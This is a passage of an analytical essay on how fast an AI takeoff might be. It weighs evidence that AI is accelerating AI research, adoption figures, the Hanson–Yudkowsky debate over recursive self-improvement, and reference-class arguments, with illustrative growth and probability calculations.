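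There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Naam argues that part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would fit the 1.4 figure. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

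Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even thezvi, who accepts METR's conclusion, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

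If progress really has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing for training:

growth in capabilities = growth from software + growth from computing

Suppose that software and computing each contributed 1 unit of growth a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 without faster growth in computing, software has to contribute 3, so software progress must triple. If software contributed two thirds of the growth to begin with, it must speed up 2.5 times. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times.

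Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on computing for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally,

software progress ∝ √(labor × experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide increasing help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI provides tenfold help today. She finds it notable that Anthropic's employees reported becoming about 12 times as productive, but METR regards those informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up an individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

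Cotra's larger claim is that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. A simple extrapolation, she says, gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose a certain amount of progress takes six months, the same amount then takes three months, then six weeks, and so on. However many steps follow, the total stays under a year. The same arithmetic produced the limit dates for transitions, and it has the same weakness, since something has to break the series. Ideas might become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or researchers might run short of computing power for experiments.

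METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and are not confident in that conclusion. People still seem to be needed for some tasks at OpenAI, where agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

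### How far AI has spread

People have adopted chatbots quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and more than 900 million in February 2026, about one in nine people in the world.

Firms have been slower. The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025. A firm counts as a user even if AI does almost none of its work, so this figure overstates the share of work that AI does. We cannot compare it directly with the figures for electric motors, which measured the share of power.

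Using AI does not necessarily change a firm's results. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 39% reported any effect on earnings. McKinsey surveys many large companies, which helps explain why its share of users is much higher than the Census Bureau's. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between use and earnings if firms had acquired the technology but had not yet reorganized around it. The gap could also arise because managers find it hard to trace a change in earnings to one cause.

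AI companies are adapting much faster. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. These researchers understand the technology, work mostly on computers and don't need a regulator's approval to change how they work. The contrast with other firms fits the idea that tools, work practices and institutions determine how fast AI is adopted, although AI use per researcher and the share of firms using AI are different measures.

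The figures therefore apply to different parts of the transition. In the table, large language models are the new kind of system, and the transition starts with GPT-3 in June 2020.

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 16 hours or more, where measurements are unreliable | Capability, which can help date an onset |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | Change in capability, which might shorten the lag or the rise |
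| Weekly ChatGPT users | More than 900 million | Rise, by number of people |
| American firms using AI | About 18% at the end of 2025 | Rise, by share of firms |
| Companies reporting any effect on earnings | 39% in 2025 | Whether the lag in economic effects is ending |

Measured by number of users, the lag lasted about two and a half years, from GPT-3 to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the rise is well under way. Measured by economic output, the lag has already lasted more than six years. World output is still growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires, and a company can report that AI has affected its earnings long before AI changes the growth rate of world output.

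## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute, and how far past transitions can shift a forecast

AI's progress and adoption so far can't show how long the rest of the transition will take, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give earlier transitions. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their posts and many of their comments.

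By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term historical trends are weak evidence about the future. In his view, they disagreed most about whether a single AI program might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

### Hanson's speedups

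Hanson started from growth rates. In his account, growth stays steady for a very long time until a much faster kind takes over with little warning. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. In other work he gave rough doubling times for each period.

| Period | What doubles | Doubling time | Speedup |
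|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | |
| Foragers | Population | 250,000 years | 136-fold |
| Farmers | Population and output | 1,000 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | Output | 15 years | 67-fold |

The first speedup compares brain size with population, so it means little. The other two differ by less than a factor of four. If the next speedup is about as large, world output would double every three to twelve weeks. In 2008, Hanson estimated a doubling time of a week to a month, and he expected the change to take a few years at most.

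Although Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, he did not expect a slow takeoff. The change he expected would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification. It could easily be a fast one in Christiano's, because output might go from doubling in 15 years to doubling in less than one, without a four-year doubling in between. But Hanson doubted that one AI would leave everyone else behind. He thought the first farmers and industrialists did not wipe out all their competitors mainly because useful information had begun to leak more easily between groups.

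Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has since advanced much faster than the technology for copying brains. This does not refute his growth estimate, which he meant to hold on average, whatever the next big innovation was. A more serious weakness is that the estimate is based on two or three speedups.

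### Yudkowsky's theory of search

Yudkowsky wanted to know what causes speedups. He treats both evolution and human invention as searches through a vast number of possible designs, nearly all of which don't work. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Life's Story Continues*, divides the pace of a search into three factors:

- the neighborhood, meaning how many better designs lie close to those already found, and how much better they are
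- the resources, such as the number of organisms in a population or the computing power available to a program
- the efficiency with which the process turns resources into searching

Most innovations leave the search process unchanged. The first animals brought a huge range of new designs within reach, because cells with the same genes could now specialize, but mutation and selection worked as before. Farming added resources to the search by supporting perhaps a hundred times as many people, who could all invent things. But more resources may not help much. Yudkowsky guessed, without working it out, that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, in which case going from a million organisms to a billion would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

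A few innovations do change how evolution works. Before sex, lineages mutated and reproduced separately. Sex let useful mutations from different lineages combine. Yudkowsky thinks such changes are rare because natural selection cannot favor something for what it will do thousands of generations later. Sex must have had some more immediate advantage, or it would have died out. The rarity of such changes therefore doesn't show that the process is hard to improve for engineers, who can plan ahead.

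Human invention has also depended on a brain that hardly changed, even as writing and science improved how people think. An AI that could redesign itself would have no such fixed part, because the system making the improvements would also improve. Yudkowsky compares the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. The distance covered grows linearly if the speed is constant, but exponentially if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered.

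A slightly more general version shows what this argument depends on. Let x be an AI's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = k·xᵃ

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much improving AI speeds up further improvement, after allowing for the fact that improvements may get harder to find. Each doubling of x takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before.

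| a | First doubling | Second | Third | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00/k | 2.00/k | 4.00/k | Steady growth, with no feedback |
| 0.5 | 0.83/k | 1.17/k | 1.66/k | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 0.69/k | 0.69/k | 0.69/k | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.59/k | 0.41/k | 0.29/k | Each doubling takes less time |

Feedback always helps, but it causes runaway acceleration only if a is greater than 1. Yudkowsky argues that improvements don't become too hard to find. His evidence is that natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, produced the human brain without needing exponentially more time for each step. But self-improvement might be easier or harder for an AI than improving brains was for natural selection. Also, if our lineage had got stuck before producing us, we would not be here to observe it. AI already does some of the work of improving AI, as METR found at Anthropic,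 but the evidence is too uncertain to say what a is.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who planned in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky found it absurd to compare a mouse with an AI that rewrites itself. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but the people who improved the tools did not become much smarter. In the model, that is a case where a is close to 0, so we can't infer from it what happens when a is large.

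### What the history of life can test

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson took Yudkowsky's theory to imply that growth should have sped up most when a new kind of search began, as with natural selection and human culture. The next largest speedups should have come with changes to an existing search, such as cells, sex, writing and science, and all other innovations should have mattered much less.

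The fossil record did not fit well. Of the five dramatic events on Hanson's list, perhaps two, cells and sex, changed the search process, and none began a new kind of search. Hanson added that human culture is far less noticeable in the fossil record than these events. Some readers objected that human artifacts are very noticeable, and that many of North America's large animals disappeared around the time people arrived.

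Hanson thought the last three speedups, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, were better evidence because more is known about them. If human culture began a new kind of search, the first humans should have caused a much larger speedup than farming or industry, but Hanson found all three to be similar in size. He also doubted that writing caused the farming speedup, because writing came thousands of years after farming began, few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He thought farming began when people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared several times before industry without much effect, so he credited industry to networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

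Yudkowsky replied that he had never held this theory. In *Life's Story Continues*, he says that an innovation can be huge without changing the search process, if it opens up enough new designs. Growth can accelerate exponentially this way, because each discovery can make more possible. He also accepts that farming came first, and that its surpluses supported the cities where people invented writing. His claim was about the future. If evolution and culture achieved all this without a process that redesigns itself, he wrote, "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion."

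In a comment on that post, Hanson suggested that he and Yudkowsky agree that an innovation's effect depends on much more than whether it changes the search process. But he had already asked why, if such changes did not cause past speedups, we should expect one to cause a speedup in the future. He also pointed out that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't mean knowing what to change.

Yudkowsky also disputed how Hanson measured progress. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It may replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is limited, the land will support fewer wolves even though evolution has produced a better hunter. Yudkowsky would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, which fossils seldom show. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his theory to history, he needed other data to support it.

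Sex shows how much the two measures can differ. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay modeled a genome as G positions, each either good or bad. Natural selection can gain only about one good position per generation without sex, but about √G with it. If G is 100 million, sex makes adaptation about 10,000 times as fast. Yet the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably already had sex, and the variety of eukaryotic fossils did not increase sharply until at least 250 million years later.

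The model leaves out a lot, and real populations with sex may not have adapted 10,000 times as fast. But if sex sped up evolution by even a small fraction of that, a much faster search had little visible effect for a very long time, presumably because something else, such as nutrients or predators, was the main constraint. This is evidence against the view that a better search process quickly transforms the world wherever it appears, but not against Yudkowsky's weaker claim, because sex did not let natural selection redesign itself. No past transition did that, so the history of life can neither confirm nor refute the weaker claim.

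### The abrupt rise of humans

Human evolution seems to offer better evidence for an abrupt takeoff. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, about 1% of the time since the first animal brains appeared. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a fairly small change in a brain can make that much difference, a small change in an AI might too.

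Christiano (2018) replies in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection was not optimizing chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. It favored whatever helped them survive and reproduce, which only partly overlaps with what a technological civilization needs. So simple changes that natural selection never favored might have made chimpanzees much better at technology. Once it did favor such changes in our ancestors, many easy improvements were available, and they came quickly.

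Unlike evolution, AI developers select for usefulness all along. They should find easy improvements as they become possible, so few would accumulate. Christiano adds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will build AI that is almost as good before anyone builds the most powerful kind. *Arguments about fast takeoff* traces most of the disagreement to what happens before powerful AI exists. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. Weaker AI has come first and found hundreds of millions of users, but it has not yet transformed the economy, so the more important half of his prediction remains untested.

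*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* draws a different lesson from human evolution. Children differ only slightly from their parents, so natural selection has to move in small steps. If small steps still led to a large and rapid gain in ability, there must be places where a slight change to a mind makes a big difference. AI developers could stumble on such places too, especially since they can't select for intelligence directly and instead use narrower measures, such as test scores. The essay considers this only weak evidence for a sudden jump. One commenter goes further and argues that evolution provides little evidence either way, because natural selection may have begun to favor intelligence very late and then made fast but smooth progress.

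The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Christiano's reply its usual name, the changing selection pressures argument. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) breaks it into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought 50% likely. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI, which he thought 30% likely. If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, these estimates give it a 15% chance of being right.

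Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives rough odds that each is the most important:

- Culture is not much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human (40%).
- Culture would have been useful, but natural selection had trouble favoring it (45%). Language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker.
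- Culture depends on complex abilities that take a long time to evolve (15%).

Only the second supports Christiano. The other two suggest that a new ability may be worth little until other abilities are in place, and then suddenly worth a lot. Ngo illustrates the first with how accurately animals copy one another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability f, the average number of attempts up to the first failure is

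1 / (1 − f)

This is 10 when f is 90%, 20 when f is 95%, and 100 when f is 99%. A small gain in accuracy can thus make a skill last much longer, which gives later generations more time to improve it. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so they would begin to last at different times, and culture as a whole could grow gradually even if each skill caught on abruptly.

Ngo's doubts about the second claim come from the history of AI. Many researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits, in 1969. If researchers overlook a good idea for years while computing power keeps growing, they may get a much larger jump when they try it. Researchers also don't design most of a modern model. Training adjusts the model's numbers to improve a score, and an important ability may not affect the score until other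 abilities are in place.

Defenders of Christiano can answer that researchers don't need to find every good idea, because as long as they keep selecting for usefulness, AI will not spend millions of years being selected for something else. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he was not sure these were the right questions. He also noted that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect a much faster takeoff than most people do.

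Whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right, human evolution is better evidence of how suddenly an ability can appear than of how quickly it changes the world. Humans took nearly 290,000 years to match the total weight of wild mammals. A long delay could also follow a sudden jump in AI's abilities, though it would not depend on enough people being born.

Evolution is a more reliable guide to what is possible than to how fast it will happen. It shows that matter can be arranged to think, and that a process without foresight can find the arrangement. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used it to set a rough upper bound on the computation needed to produce transformative AI. She estimated that the nervous systems of our animal ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10^41 calculations in total. The bound is uncertain because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. It helps estimate when AI might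 arrive, rather than how long takeoff would last.

### The reference-class problem

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which past events resemble AI. Hanson argued that resemblance depends on the question. For example, we compare a hammer's weight with that of other objects to judge how hard it is to carry, but we compare its color and texture to judge how it would look on a wall. Hanson was asking about growth, so he used ideas that economists had tested on other cases of growth. By those standards, the arrival of humans, farming and industry resembles that of AI.

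Yudkowsky objected that putting these events in one class with self-improving AI assumes most of what Hanson wanted to prove. He thought past cases are a good guide only when the same causes are at work, as when someone uses the time similar projects took to estimate how long a new one will take. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers produced that trend. If the engineers thought a million times as fast, Yudkowsky would expect chips to improve faster than the past trend.

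Yudkowsky applied the same test to Hanson's forecast. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would double in about seven years. If it were an AI that redesigned itself, he expected far faster growth. He saw no reason to predict a doubling time of a month in both cases. Hanson replied that his figure was an average over innovations that might have very different effects.

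Someone who is unsure whether AI belongs in a reference class can take an average in a similar way. Let "slow" mean that takeoff lasts decades or centuries, as in Bostrom's classification. Then let

- s be the chance that AI shares the dynamics of the reference class
- q be the chance of a slow takeoff if it does
- p be the chance of a slow takeoff if it doesn't, based on everything else we know about AI

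The chance of a slow takeoff is

s·q + (1 − s)·p

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.5 and s is 0.2. If the reference class strongly favors a slow takeoff, with q at 0.9, the forecast is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

If the class strongly favors a faster takeoff, with q at 0.1, the forecast is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

So even a one-sided reference class moves the forecast by only eight percentage points. The shift equals s·(q − p), so with these values of s and p it would be at most ten points, even if every past case had gone the same way. The table shows how the result depends on s, again for illustration only.

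| Chance that AI shares the dynamics (s) | Forecast if q = 0.9 | Forecast if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth rates did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. If we treat "the series continues" as "AI shares its dynamics", this implies that his s was between 0.5 and 0.75. That is high enough for the past to matter a lot, but it applies to Hanson's series, not to the major evolutionary transitions.

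More past cases can make us surer of q, but they don't raise s. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be slow as (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier cases were slow. If all eight transitions on the original list had been slow, this would give 9/10. But "slow" here means only that they took decades or more, and no organism that spreads by reproducing could have taken over the world in less. A ninth slow transition would raise q slightly, but it would be no evidence about whether AI faces the same limit.

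The two forecasts that people draw from past transitions can also cancel each other out. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will follow the pattern of long lags, with q at 0.9, and another 20% chance that it will follow a pattern of shrinking intervals and ever faster spread, with q at 0.1. The remaining 60% goes to neither, with p at 0.5:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50

This is the forecast they would have made without either pattern.

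To justify a higher s, someone would have to identify a cause that slowed several past transitions and show that it also limits AI. The case would be stronger if this cause predicted the length of a lag that nobody had used to develop the theory. If such a test were five times as likely to succeed when AI shares the dynamics as when it doesn't, a success would raise the odds on shared dynamics from 1:4 to 5:4, which puts s at about 0.56. With q at 0.9 and p still at 0.5, the chance of a slow takeoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.72.

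The past transitions are far from passing such a test. The time each took to become dominant, as a share of the interval before it, varies more than a thousandfold, and the likely causes of delay range from scarce phosphorus to a lack of schools. Inventions such as electricity and the computer should get a higher s, because they had to spread through firms, laws and habits much like those AI must spread through. But a forecast based on these inventions doesn't depend on comparing AI to evolutionary transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes.
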